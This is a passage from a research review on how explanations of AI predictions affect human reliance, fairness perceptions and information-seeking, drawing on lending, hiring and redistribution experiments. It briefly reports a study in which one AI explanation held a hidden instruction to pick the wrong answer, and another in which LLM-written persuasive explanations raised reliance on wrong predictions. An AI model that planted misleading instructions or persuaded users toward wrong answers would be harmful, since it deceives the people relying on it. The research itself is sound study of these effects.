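| Agrees with it from the start | 56 | 8 |
| Disagrees at first, then switches | 14 | 4 |
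| Disagrees and keeps her own decision | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

The four measures are:

- agreement rate = final decisions that match the prediction / all decisions = (56 + 14 + 8 + 4) / 100 = 82%
- switch rate = switches to the prediction / initial disagreements = (14 + 4) / (14 + 4 + 10 + 8) = 50%
- overreliance = wrong predictions followed / all wrong predictions = (8 + 4) / 20 = 60%
- underreliance = right predictions rejected / all right predictions = 10 / 80 = 12.5%

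The officer's first decisions are right in 68 cases (56 + 12) and her final ones in 78 (70 + 8), so the system helps her, but she would have got 80 right by always following it.

The agreement rate looks high mainly because the officer and the system often reach the same conclusion independently. Overreliance can look high for a similar reason. The officer follows 12 wrong predictions, but she had already made the same mistake in eight of those cases, so the system misled her in only four. Researchers can't separate these cases unless they record a first decision or have a comparison group that decides without the system.

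Some systems also let users hand over a decision altogether. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) study whether explanations change people's confidence in their own ability, and whether that change affects their choice to delegate a task to the system.

### Deciding before or after seeing the prediction

Asking people to decide first might also make them think for themselves. This approach reduced overreliance in a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, but *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite.

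Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and judged whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. Half saw the prediction immediately, and the other half made a first decision before seeing it. Within each half, some also saw the three features that best supported the prediction. The 298 people who completed the study each received £3, regardless of their accuracy.

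Those who decided first were right 67 percent of the time before they saw the prediction. Final accuracy across all groups was 73 percent, the same as the system's. When people disagreed with the system at first, they switched 35 percent of the time. Deciding first increased the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 58 percent, enough to raise overreliance from 50 to 61 percent, for example. Explanations had no significant effect on overreliance.

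Spillner and colleagues point out that a lack of effort doesn't easily explain this result. Indifferent participants would probably accept the prediction if they saw it immediately, but stick to their first answer if they had already given one, which would make deciding first look better, not worse. However, the system was wrong about only four students, the same four for every participant, so the result may depend on the details of those cases. The researchers also chose the errors at random and wrote rules to generate matching explanations, so the explanations could not reveal why the system was wrong, as real ones sometimes do.

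The workflow also changed how explanations affected trust. Among people who decided first, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among those who saw the prediction immediately, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. Testing only one workflow could therefore lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion about the other. Trust was also a poor guide to behaviour, since its correlation with the agreement rate was 0.25.

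The safest approach for a bank is to test explanations in the workflow its loan officers will use. To learn how often the system changes their minds, the bank can collect first decisions from a separate group.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can argue fluently for a prediction, which may persuade people even when the prediction is wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether someone earned more than a certain income, and half whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right roughly 70 percent of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the others also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Each participant made 20 decisions for a flat $5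 and learned after each one whether they had been right.

People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. Extremely persuasive ones had no significant effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. None of the explanations significantly changed how often people were right.

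An exploratory analysis suggests why. People given explanations followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and in some conditions the increase was larger for the wrong ones. But this leaves accuracy unchanged only if the gains and losses cancel out. If the model is right 70 percent of the time and people follow both kinds of prediction 5 percentage points more often, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 percentage points. For accuracy to stay the same, reliance on wrong predictions would have to rise more than twice as much as reliance on right ones.

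The experiment could easily have missed a gain of 2 points. Eighty people read each kind of explanation, which gave the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. With 20 decisions per person, luck alone gives individual scores a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the study could reliably detect only differences of more than 4 points. The explanations clearly didn't make people much better at the task, but they may have helped or harmed them slightly.

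### Financial advice and lotteries

Users of a real system often see it fail, and may then stop using it. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021) studied this with an online game for real money, in which people could adopt the advice of an algorithmic financial adviser. Early in the game, explanations that gave the model's accuracy led more people to adopt the advice. The kind of explanation mattered less as long as the adviser made no mistakes. After a failure, adoption fell less among people who had received more detailed explanations, based on either features or accuracy. Continuing to follow the adviser is sensible after a single unlucky prediction, but loses money if the model has stopped working.

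In some tasks, the best advice depends on the user's preferences. In *Humans in XAI* (Lammert et al., 2024), 742 people repeatedly chose between a safer and a riskier lottery as the odds of the larger prize improved, a standard method by Holt and Laury. A computer-generated character called Floka gave advice with one of four kinds of explanation, or with none. The transparent explanation gave full information, the guided one gave only the most important points, and the other two appealed to emotion or authority.

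Lammert and colleagues measured whether participants followed the advice, how far their choices were from it, and whether they reacted against it. Participants relied on the advice more with guided explanations than with transparent ones, which fits the idea that too much detail overwhelms people. In some comparisons, giving no explanation also led to more reliance.

Researchers cannot tell from these measures whether people relied too much on the advice. A cautious person who rejects a risky lottery may be making the right choice for herself, even if the lottery pays more on average. To measure overreliance, researchers would first need to know how much risk each participant wants to take, which they could estimate, for example, from lottery choices made before any advice.

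## Games in which participants are the ones decided about

In the games described so far, participants made decisions with a system's help. To study applicants, researchers have to let the system decide and have the decision affect the participant. They can't put someone's house at risk, but they can have the system refuse a loan worth 30 cents, hire people for a small paid task or redistribute money participants have earned, which lets participants respond with more than a rating.

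### Giving participants something to lose

The first of two papers on lending, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2022), reports an experiment in which 809 American crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, played small-business owners. Each received 600 coins and a random profile with a credit score and a group, red or blue. Applying for a loan cost 50 coins, and approval brought in 100. After one required application, participants could apply up to nine more times or leave. Their remaining coins became a bonus, at $1.50 per 500 coins.

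An application with probability p of approval changes a participant's balance by 100p − 50 coins on average. The supposed AI model was a table of such probabilities. Its fair version approved 70 percent of applications from people with high scores and 30 percent from people with low scores, so high scorers gained an average of 20 coins per application and low scorers lost 20. A low scorer who cared only about expected earnings would leave at the first opportunity, however fair the bank seemed.

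The same difficulty affects every behaviour that might reveal acceptance.

| Behaviour | What it costs the participant | What it may reflect besides acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Applying again instead of leaving | The application fee | Good prospects, or a taste for risk |
| Trying to qualify | Money or effort | The return on improving |
| Working harder | Effort | A guess about how much work is enough |
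| Appealing | A fee or time | The chance of winning |
| Paying for another decision-maker | The price | Hope of a better result |
| Punishing whoever is responsible | Some of one's own money, or nothing | A dislike of unequal pay |

### Staying with an unfair lender

The unfair version of the bank approved 90 percent of high scorers and 40 percent of low scorers in the red group, but 50 and 20 percent in the blue group. Blue participants applied 0.69 fewer times than participants who faced the fair bank, and rated the system as less fair. Red participants did not give the bank a lower fairness rating for favouring them. People who liked taking risks stayed longer and gave higher fairness ratings.

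In a second experiment, Gemalmaz and Yin put every participant in the red group with the same chances of approval, and varied only how the bank treated the blue group. Whether participants stayed depended mainly on their own chances, while their fairness ratings also depended on how the bank treated the blue group. Leaving is therefore a poor measure of perceived fairness, even though the two changed together in the first experiment.

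Gemalmaz and Yin (2024), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models*, then let participants pay 5 coins before each application to try to raise their credit score by one level. Each level raised the probability of approval by 7 percentage points. The first experiment had 368 participants, and every attempt had a 44 percent chance of success. The second, with 713 participants, made improvement harder either for people with high scores or for people with low scores. The third, with 416, replaced the red and blue groups with participants' own gender, and the unfair bank favoured men.

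The bank's fairness did not reliably affect how often people applied or tried to improve in any of the experiments. In the first, participants made an average of 4.11 attempts to improve under either bank, and applied 6.23 times to the fair bank and 6.58 times to the unfair one. But those in the disadvantaged group rated the unfair bank 1.41 points lower on a scale from 6 to 30, and women in the third experiment rated it 1.38 points lower. The difference was largest, at 2.14 points, when improvement was hardest for people with low scores.

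The payoffs help explain why attempts to improve did not change. An attempt raised the value of each application from that round on by 0.44 × 7 ≈ 3.1 coins on average, so it paid for itself if the participant meant to apply at least twice, counting that round. The unfair bank shifted everyone's chances up or down by 10 points but did not change the gain from a better score, so participants who thought the bank was outrageous had the same financial reason to improve as those who thought it was fair.

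Gemalmaz and Yin suggest that the chance to improve made people think more about earnings and less about fairness, which would explain why disadvantaged participants no longer left early. But the new experiments had no comparison group without that chance. The discrimination was also milder, since high scorers in the blue group lost 10 points, compared with 20 in 2022. Although each experiment alone is compatible with a drop as large as the earlier 0.69 applications, the average of the estimates, weighted by precision, is a drop of only 0.07, with a plausible range from a drop of about 0.5 to a rise of 0.4. Discrimination therefore probably affected staying less than before, though the reason is unclear.

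Gemalmaz and Yin warn against treating equal engagement across groups as a sign that a system is fair. They also suggest that telling people how to qualify could retain customers while developers fix an unfair system. A bank could also use counterfactual explanations to retain customers without fixing the system.

### Choosing who decides

Another way to reveal a preference is to let participants choose their decision-maker. Chugunova and Luhan did this in *Ruled by robots* (2022; published in *Public Choice* in 2024), an online experiment with 362 people from a German university's participant pool.

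Participants earned tokens by a coin toss (luck), by counting zeros (effort) and by solving a puzzle from an intelligence test (talent). The researchers then paired them and asked each player whether another participant or an algorithm should redistribute the tokens. The human decider received a flat €10 and an instruction to be fair. The algorithm was based on a survey of 506 people, who had said what they would consider a fair division. If the two players disagreed, the decider was chosen at random.

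Players chose the algorithm about 64 percent of the time. The 1,152 choices came from only 192 people, but the majority is convincing even if each person counts once. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to prefer an algorithm when a human might be biased. To make bias possible, they had everyone choose between a painting by Klee and one by Kandinsky, and showed some groups who had chosen which painting. Showing this information made no difference to the choice of decision-maker.

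Yet preferring a type of decision-maker beforehand did not guarantee satisfaction with its decisions, as participants were slightly more satisfied with the human ones. When Chugunova and Luhan compared ratings by the same person, human decisions also scored about a quarter of a point higher for fairness on a 7-point scale, although the difference was not significant across all participants. The gap was much larger, about 1.4 points, between consistent decisions and those that mixed principles, for example by redistributing tokens earned through talent but not those won by luck. The algorithm treated each kind of token separately, so it mixed principles more often than humans did, in 12 percent of decisions compared with 5 percent.

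Choosing was free, so the experiment shows which option people preferred but not how strongly. Fumagalli and colleagues (2022) measured how much participants would pay for a human or an algorithm to evaluate their work. *The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) reports that they found no clear overall preference, but that people who wanted a human and got an algorithm lost more than people in the opposite situation.

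### Working less and sharing less

Employees who dislike how a company assesses them may work less. Strobel tested this with a game in which a manager decided whether a worker got a bonus. The manager saw the worker's performance before deciding in the ordinary process, but in the automated one set a threshold in advance for an algorithm to apply. Workers chose a level of performance instead of performing a task, which ruled out differences in skill and tiredness.

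Participants chose significantly lower performance under the automated process, whether the manager or chance had selected that process. They rated the two processes as about equally fair and trustworthy, which suggests that they did not choose lower performance out of resentment of automation. But they held different beliefs about the performance they needed for a bonus under each process, which researchers could not have learned by recording effort alone.

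Participants can also reward or punish the person responsible for a system. For *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, Estornell, Zhang and colleagues (2024) told 1,404 crowd workers that an algorithm would decide whether to hire them to label pictures of dogs. All labelled ten pictures as a test, and those hired labelled three more for another 50 cents. Each worker then received $1 and could share it with the person who had supposedly chosen the algorithm. Economists call this a dictator game, because the other person has no say in the division.

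One algorithm supposedly used only performance on the test. A second added eyesight and age, and a third added the occupation and income of the worker's parents. Some workers also saw how accurate each algorithm was, and the third was always the most accurate.

Hired workers gave higher fairness ratings but were no more likely to share the dollar. Among rejected workers who had not seen the accuracy figures, ratings hardly differed between the algorithms. However, significantly fewer of them shared money when the algorithm had used information about their parents, which suggests an objection that their ratings did not show. When workers knew that this information made the algorithm more accurate, they were more generous towards the person who had chosen that algorithm.

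This result is fragile. Estornell and colleagues clarified the instructions partway through and analysed sharing only among the 928 workers who saw the new version. If the groups were equally large, only about 50 rejected workers per algorithm were in the condition without accuracy figures. Sharing also depends on how generous people are and whom they blame, since the money went to a person rather than to the algorithm.

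### Spectators with other people's money

*Fairness perceptions of algorithms and proxy information* (2020) reports an experiment in which nobody applied for a loan and no algorithm decided about anyone, though it is easy to mistake for a study of loan applicants. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, carried out the experiment for the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the government on data and AI.

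Participants playing bankers chose between two strategies. Bank A, which used ordinary financial information, earned them £5. Bank B, which used advanced computing and more personal data, earned them £6.50. Another 1,828 people acted as spectators. Each saw one banker who had chosen A and one who had chosen B, and could move money between them in steps of 25p at no cost to themselves. The team carried out one in five of the spectators' decisions.

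Spectators who read a neutral description of Bank B moved an average of 28p from its banker to the other banker. The average was 62p among those who read that the bank's data might lead it to offer men and women different amounts of credit, 63p if the difference was between ethnic groups, and 76p if it depended on people's social media presence. These last three averages did not differ significantly from one another.

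Moving 75p makes the bankers' pay equal, so a smaller transfer may only reflect a dislike of inequality. Transfers above 75p are better evidence of punishment, and their share was 17.5 percent with the neutral description and 33 percent with the others. For comparison, when asked to imagine that Bank B avoided tax, spectators who had read the neutral description said they would move £1.55.

The experiment shows that onlookers will use other people's money to express disapproval of how a bank uses data. Customers and applicants could behave very differently, because a customer who leaves a bank has to find another one and a refused applicant may have nowhere else to go.

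### Adding an explanation to a game

Few of these experiments say much about explanations, because most varied something else.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What really made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemalmaz and Yin (2022 and 2024) | The decision rule | A table of approval probabilities |
| Chugunova and Luhan | The decision-maker, and what it knew about group membership | A participant or an algorithm built from a survey |
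| Strobel | When the manager decided, and who chose the process | A participant acting as manager |
| Estornell and colleagues | The information an algorithm supposedly used, and whether workers saw its accuracy | Chance |
| Behavioural Insights Team | The description of a bank's use of data | The spectators |

Estornell and colleagues and the Behavioural Insights Team came closest, since they varied what people read about a system, but they gave nobody a reason for an individual decision. Strobel also summarises an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024), in which workers chose whether a human manager or an algorithm would make a hiring decision about them. Workers were no more likely to choose the algorithm when they were told how it worked. They chose it more often when they knew that it ignored gender, but this changed the rule as well as the explanation.

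*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024) is a useful model for testing explanations. It concerns a procedure for allocating school places, among other things, in which people do best by ranking the options in their true order of preference. The researchers varied how they described the procedure and its properties, then measured whether participants understood the description, whether they understood that honest ranking was safe, and whether they ranked honestly. Participants earned money for correct answers and for the outcome of the allocation, so the researchers could see whether better understanding led to better choices.

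In a version of the lending game that could test explanations, a participant with a 30 percent chance of approval has just been refused. She knows that changing one of two items in her profile, the loan amount or the repayment term, would raise her chance to 70 percent, but she doesn't know which. Changing an item costs 5 coins, and a new application costs 50. For another 10 coins, she can have a person apply the same rule. The researchers randomly give her no explanation, a placebo explanation or a counterfactual one that names the right item. The table shows how many coins she gains or loses on average from each choice.

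| Choice after the refusal | No explanation | Placebo | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apply again unchanged | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Change one item and apply | −5 | −5 | +15 |
| Change one item and pay for a person to decide | −15 | −15 | +5 |

Without a useful explanation, she has to guess which item to change, so her chance of approval averages 50 percent and she loses an average of 5 coins (50 − 55 = −5). With the counterfactual, she gains 15 (70 − 55). More people should therefore apply again after a counterfactual, even if they resent the system as much as before. The first two columns are identical, so if more people apply again after a placebo than after no explanation, the wording must be the cause, not the money.

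Choosing a human decision-maker costs 10 coins in every column and never improves the odds. If fewer of the people who apply again pay for one after seeing a counterfactual, that suggests the explanation made the system more acceptable. But the explanation also changes who applies again, so this comparison needs care. Asking everyone in advance which decision-maker they would want if they applied would avoid the problem.

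The ultimatum game allows for a more hostile response. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes a version in which one person proposes how to divide $10 and another accepts or rejects the offer. If the second person rejects it, both get nothing. Researchers could have a system make the offer on the first person's behalf and vary the reason it gives. Someone who rejects $3 gives up that money to deny the other person $7, which is hard to dismiss as politeness or carelessness. The first person has to be real, because rejecting the offer punishes nobody if the $7 would have gone to a computer.

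Participants may also respond by cheating. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people reported the number on a card and could earn €15 times the number they reported. A human or an algorithm decided whether to check the report and whether to reduce the payment if it was false. Someone with a 1 on the card could earn €15 by reporting it honestly. If they reported a 5 instead, they could earn €75 if the lie succeeded or €7.50 if their payment was reduced. Researchers could vary how the auditor explains its checks, but an explanation that reveals when checks are unlikely would also make lying more profitable.

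### Real and staged decisions

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, appear to have studied a decision with much higher stakes. They told 590 crowd workers that the platform was trying out an algorithm to award its Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Participants submitted their worker IDs so that the algorithm could evaluate their records and then learned whether they had passed.

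Wang and colleagues assigned the outcomes at random, without an algorithm examining anyone's record, and revealed this to participants at the end. Among the 579 people they analysed, those who were told they had failed rated the process 1.04 points less fair on a 7-point scale. Error rates that differed between demographic groups lowered ratings by only 0.40 points. Ratings did not differ significantly overall between participants who read that the organisation published details of the algorithm and those who read that it published nothing. But neither group was given any details, so this was hardly a test of explanations.

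Experimental economists generally reject designs that deceive participants. Researchers may leave things out but must not tell participants anything false, and the journal *Experimental Economics* does not publish studies that break this rule. The main reason is that payments only work as incentives if participants believe what they are told about them. People who learn that they were lied to in one study may doubt what they are told in the next, which harms other researchers too.

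Participants may not believe instructions even when they are true. The Behavioural Insights Team offered spectators a screenshot of the payment as proof, but only 79 percent believed the bankers would get their money. Those who believed it moved 30p more on average than those who did not. Disbelief probably explains some of that difference, though the two groups may also differ in other ways.

Psychologists more often accept deception if an important question can't practically be answered without it. The American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids deception about anything likely to cause severe emotional distress. It also requires researchers to let participants withdraw their data and to explain the deception as early as they can. This explanation, called a debriefing, is meant to correct false beliefs and undo harm. Estornell and colleagues made up both their algorithms and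 the accuracy figures. They obtained ethical approval on condition that they debriefed everyone in detail, and they received no complaints.

The third experiment in Gemalmaz and Yin's later paper shows why researchers may be tempted to deceive participants. Studying real discrimination against women without deception would have meant paying women less. The researchers told participants that their bonus would depend on their final balance but paid everyone $3.30, the most that anyone could have earned. Because nobody received less than promised, this deception is easier to defend than a false rejection, but it still violates the economists' norm against deception.

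Keeping to that norm takes work. Chugunova and Luhan had to survey 506 people to build an algorithm they could describe truthfully. The Behavioural Insights Team wanted every spectator to see a pair of real bankers who had made different choices, so it first recruited 760 bankers, matched them by their decisions and ran a separate session for some of the leftover pairs.

Deception lets researchers set outcomes more freely, but it limits what they can learn about explanations. If they reject a worker at random, any specific reason they give her is false. They also cannot test whether she can predict the system's next decision or use the explanation to get a better result, because there is no real system.

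Researchers can often avoid the problem by giving participants random profiles and applying a real rule to those profiles, as in the loan example. Chance then determines who gets refused, but each refusal has a true explanation. This does not work when the decision depends on participants' own characteristics, such as their gender or work record.

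## Measuring whether people want an explanation and what they will pay

It is easy to say that companies should explain their decisions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, 85 percent of businesses believe that transparency is critical to winning consumers' trust. Looking at an explanation takes at least some time and attention, but in most of the experiments described so far, the explanation appeared automatically, so participants never had to decide whether it was worth the effort. Even conjoint studies measure which explanation people prefer, not whether they want one at all.

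When people can choose whether to get an explanation, many decline. The Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights* describes an experiment in which 363 business students set the nightly price of a rental home. A human or an AI adviser then recommended a different price, and the students could ask for the reasons before choosing their final price. Only half asked, and they were less likely to ask the AI than the human. Many of those who asked still kept their original price.

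People also don't necessarily read an explanation that is already on the screen. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) studied 283 people who did the student dropout task described earlier and made a first decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. In 44.8 percent of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. In part of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent of those shown it did not follow it.

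Participants were not necessarily careless. They seem to have read closely only when they expected to learn something. They spent about 46 percent less time on the final decision when the AI agreed with their first choice, as it did for everyone in the case with the hidden instruction. Those who made their final decision in under two seconds were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those who took more than 20 seconds.

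*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies a theory by the psychologist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein to explanations of AI. In this theory, people seek information when they think it could help them act, feel better or understand more, and avoid it when they expect the opposite. An applicant who was refused a loan might skip the explanation because she expects it to hurt, while a loan officer might skip it because she has already decided. A researcher who only counts clicks cannot tell these two reasons apart.

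### Real loans with optional explanations

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, the economist Alex Chan (2026) studied why people skip explanations by having participants act as loan officers for a private American lender. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2,512 people took part online. Participants considered pairs of unemployed people who each wanted $10,000 for living expenses, and saw details such as income, family size, race and gender. An AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10 percent and the other's above 90 percent.

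Summaries of the experiment disagree about what participants then had to decide. The Harvard Business School AI Institute says they divided one loan between the two borrowers. This resembles a plan that Chan registered in April 2025, in which participants would split $10,000 either equally or 90 to 10 in favour of the low-risk borrower. But the final registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), filed just before the experiment began, has participants approve either one or both of two $10,000 loans. Rand's account matches this version. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the borrower it favoured, or override it and fund both.

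The number of loans affects how to interpret an override. If there is only one loan to split, helping the high-risk borrower takes money from the low-risk borrower. With two loans, helping the high-risk borrower puts only the lender's money at risk, so participants could act on a concern about discrimination without harming the low-risk borrower.

The loans were real, but a participant's decision counted only if Chan randomly selected their response. Chan planned to exclude anyone who could not say what their answers might determine. *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper, reports that one group of participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while the other could earn $1.00 depending on whether the loan was repaid.

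About 80 percent of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation. The two figures are not quite comparable because, in the registered design, only about a quarter of participants could decline the risk scores, and the offer of an explanation came afterwards, when many may have felt they knew enough.

The effect of pay is more informative. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the risk scores and less likely to look at the explanation. When the offer suggested that the explanation could reveal the role of race and gender, these participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those with a fixed bonus. Altiorem reports a difference of 8.8 points, apparently for all versions of the offer combined.

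When an explanation showed participants that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, the share who treated the two borrowers equally rose by 7.4 percentage points. Altiorem gives this as an increase of 40.6 percent, which implies a rise from about 18 to 26 percent. Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy did not account for the change, so they were probably objecting to the discrimination rather than doubting the prediction. An explanation could therefore make the profitable decision harder to justify for someone whose bonus depended on repayment.

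### When skipping counts as wilful ignorance

Wilful ignorance is deliberately avoiding information that would make a selfish choice feel wrong. Economists usually study it with a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang published in 2007, which *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) describes. A participant chooses between $6 and $5 for herself. Her choice also determines whether another person gets $1 or $5, but she doesn't know which option is better for that person unless she clicks a button. In the original experiment, 44 percent chose without clicking.

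In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, 40 percent of the 6,531 participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. People were 15.6 percentage points less likely to act altruistically when they could avoid this information than when they received it automatically.

Chan's participants were in a similar position, but they may also have skipped the explanation for more innocent reasons, such as wanting to finish quickly or expecting technical language. These reasons could explain why many of the 55 percent skipped. They do not readily explain why people skipped more often when their bonus depended on repayment, so only this additional skipping is evidence of wilful ignorance.

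To test whether the difference between the two pay groups had to do with discrimination, Chan ran a version that replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. The pay, the risk scores and the effort of reading stayed the same. The difference almost disappeared, so participants with money at stake did not simply dislike explanations or want to save time.

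This test does not rule out another interpretation. Participants who had already decided to choose whatever paid them more may have had no use for an explanation, while those with a fixed bonus may have wanted to know about discrimination before deciding. Without race and gender, neither group would have had much reason to look at an explanation, and the gap would disappear. The invented percentages below show how both interpretations could produce the same gaps.

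| Share who look at the explanation | Race and gender shown: fixed bonus | Race and gender shown: repayment bonus | Phone numbers shown: fixed bonus | Phone numbers shown: repayment bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People avoid moral discomfort | 50% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| People have no use for the explanation | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In both rows, the gap between the pay groups is 10 points with race and gender and zero with phone numbers. To tell the rows apart, a researcher has to examine the participants whose only bonus is for repayment. If they are avoiding discomfort, fewer of them should look at the explanation when the borrowers differ in race and gender than when they differ in phone numbers. If the explanation is useless to them, the share who look should stay the same. Both reasons could also play a part.

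Such comparisons need large groups. With 250 people in each of the four groups, the standard error would be about 4.5 points for one gap and 6.3 points for the difference between the two gaps. Even if the gap fell from 10 points to zero, the change would not be statistically significant. Chan planned for 2,500 participants but divided them among two pay schemes and several versions of the offer and the borrower descriptions.

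Research on the original game also gives reason for caution. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (Exley and Kessler, 2023) added control conditions in which avoiding information could not help people preserve a good image of themselves. In an early version of the paper, with 4,626 participants, 66 to 81 percent of the avoidance remained in these conditions. Some people avoided information out of laziness, inattention or confusion, and others because they didn't want bad news or disliked weighing their own interests against someone else's. The published version, with 6,421 participants, also concludes that image concerns matter, but much less than one might expect.

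In another part of Chan's experiment, participants could pay one cent for each dollar they took from someone else's bonus. Altiorem reports that they took away 13.3 percent of the earnings of people who had accepted a biased recommendation while their bonus depended on repayment. The penalty was 51 percent higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered. This shows how people judge wilful ignorance in others, but not how often people skipped an explanation because of it.

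Screen layout can also change the results. Grossman and Hua report that in one experiment far fewer people remained ignorant when they had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing, and fewer still when the information appeared by default. In another experiment, putting the choice to look on a separate screen substantially reduced ignorance. If a bank puts its explanations behind a small link, a low click rate therefore does not prove that loan officers or customers do not want them.

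### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure

A choice between looking and not looking does not reveal how much someone wants an explanation. Asking for a price would, but people who expect to pay what they say have a reason to understate it. In 1964, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a procedure that removes this reason:

1. The participant states the most she would pay to see the explanation. This is her bid.
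2. A computer draws a price at random.
3. If the price is no higher than her bid, she pays the price, not her bid, and sees the explanation.
4. If the price is higher than her bid, she pays nothing and does not see it.

The participant's bid determines whether she buys but does not affect the price. Suppose the explanation is worth 40 cents to her, and every price from 0 to 100 cents is equally likely.

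| Bid | Chance of buying | Average price if she buys | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 20% | 10 cents | 0.2 × (40 − 10) = 6 cents |
| 40 cents | 40% | 20 cents | 0.4 × (40 − 20) = 8 cents |
| 60 cents | 60% | 30 cents | 0.6 × (40 − 30) = 6 cents |

If she bids 60 cents, she also buys at prices between 40 and 60, which are more than the explanation is worth to her. This happens 20 percent of the time and costs her 10 cents on average, or 2 cents per bid. If she bids 20 cents, she misses the prices between 20 and 40, at which she would have gained 10 cents on average, so she again loses 2 cents per bid. In general, when prices start at zero and are equally likely:

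average loss = (bid − true value)² / (2 × highest possible price)

Small errors therefore cost bidders very little. Someone whose bid is 5 cents off loses an eighth of a cent on average, which gives them little reason to think carefully.

A bigger problem is that many people misunderstand the procedure. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, gave participants a card they could exchange for $2 and asked how much they would sell it for. The best answer is $2, but only about 17 percent gave it. Cason and Plott attribute the errors to people who believed they would receive the price they named, as in an ordinary sale. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated the errors, with only 8 percent naming $2. However, they found that this misconception could not also explain people's choices in closely related tasks.

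If the misconception does affect bids, bids for explanations should understate what the explanations are worth to people, because buyers believe that a lower bid gets them a lower price.

Comparisons between bids are more trustworthy than the bids themselves. In *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method*, Späth (2023) gave 150 people in a laboratory a virtual object worth either 30 or 60 units. Only 5 percent of those with the 30-unit object and 13 percent of those with the 60-unit object named a price that maximised their earnings. The average price was 54 units for the 30-unit object and 73 for the 60-unit one, so the method ranked the objects correctly. But it understated the difference between them, since people asked only 35 percent more for an object worth twice as much.

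Better instructions might help. Späth kept the instructions deliberately minimal, and people who spent longer reading them were more likely to name the right price, though they may have been more careful in general. Späth also cites a field study in Uganda in which about 86 percent of bids were rational. Researchers who want to price explanations can first let participants practise with an object of known value to see how many understand the rules.

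### The two-year gap in the applicant's career

Chan used this procedure in a second experiment, without the conflict between money and fairness. The registration, *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), gives a planned sample of 1,000 participants. Participants had to predict whether a real past applicant had repaid a loan, and earned a bonus if they were right. An AI had labelled the applicant "high risk". They could pay to see the main feature behind the label, such as a two-year gap in the applicant's employment.

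After their first bid, participants learned for free, from a private note, that the applicant had spent those two years in an accredited training programme and had not been dismissed. The AI did not have this information, and in the data it had learned from, gaps usually meant that someone had lost their job. Participants then bid again.

The note makes the explanation more useful, but to see why, participants have to consider two cases before they know which one applies. If the gap caused the label, the AI has misread a harmless fact and the applicant may well have repaid. If something else caused the label, the note is irrelevant and the warning still holds. Working out what one would do in each possible case is called contingent reasoning. Each cell in the invented example below shows the best prediction and the chance that it is right.

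| Main feature behind the label | Before the note | After the note |
|---|---|---|
| Employment gap | Default, 80% | Repaid, 80% |
| Something else | Default, 80% | Default, 80% |

Before the note, the participant should predict a default whatever the explanation is, so seeing it cannot raise her bonus. She might still pay a little out of curiosity. After the note, her prediction depends on the explanation. If both features are equally likely, she will be right half the time without the explanation and 80 percent of the time with it. With a $1 bonus, the explanation is worth 30 cents to her, plus whatever she would pay out of curiosity.

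Real participants did the opposite, lowering their bids by an average of 25.6 percent after they received the note. Perhaps they felt they now knew what mattered about the gap and no longer needed an explanation. Bids rose by 23.7 percent among participants who also received a short guide to the two cases.

Since every participant bid first without the note and then with it, boredom or fading curiosity could also have lowered the second bid. But this would have affected participants with the guide too, and Chan assigned the guide at random, so the guide probably caused most of the difference between the groups. It may have helped people reason, or it may have made them think the researcher expected higher bids. Checking whether people with the guide also made better use of the explanations they bought would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

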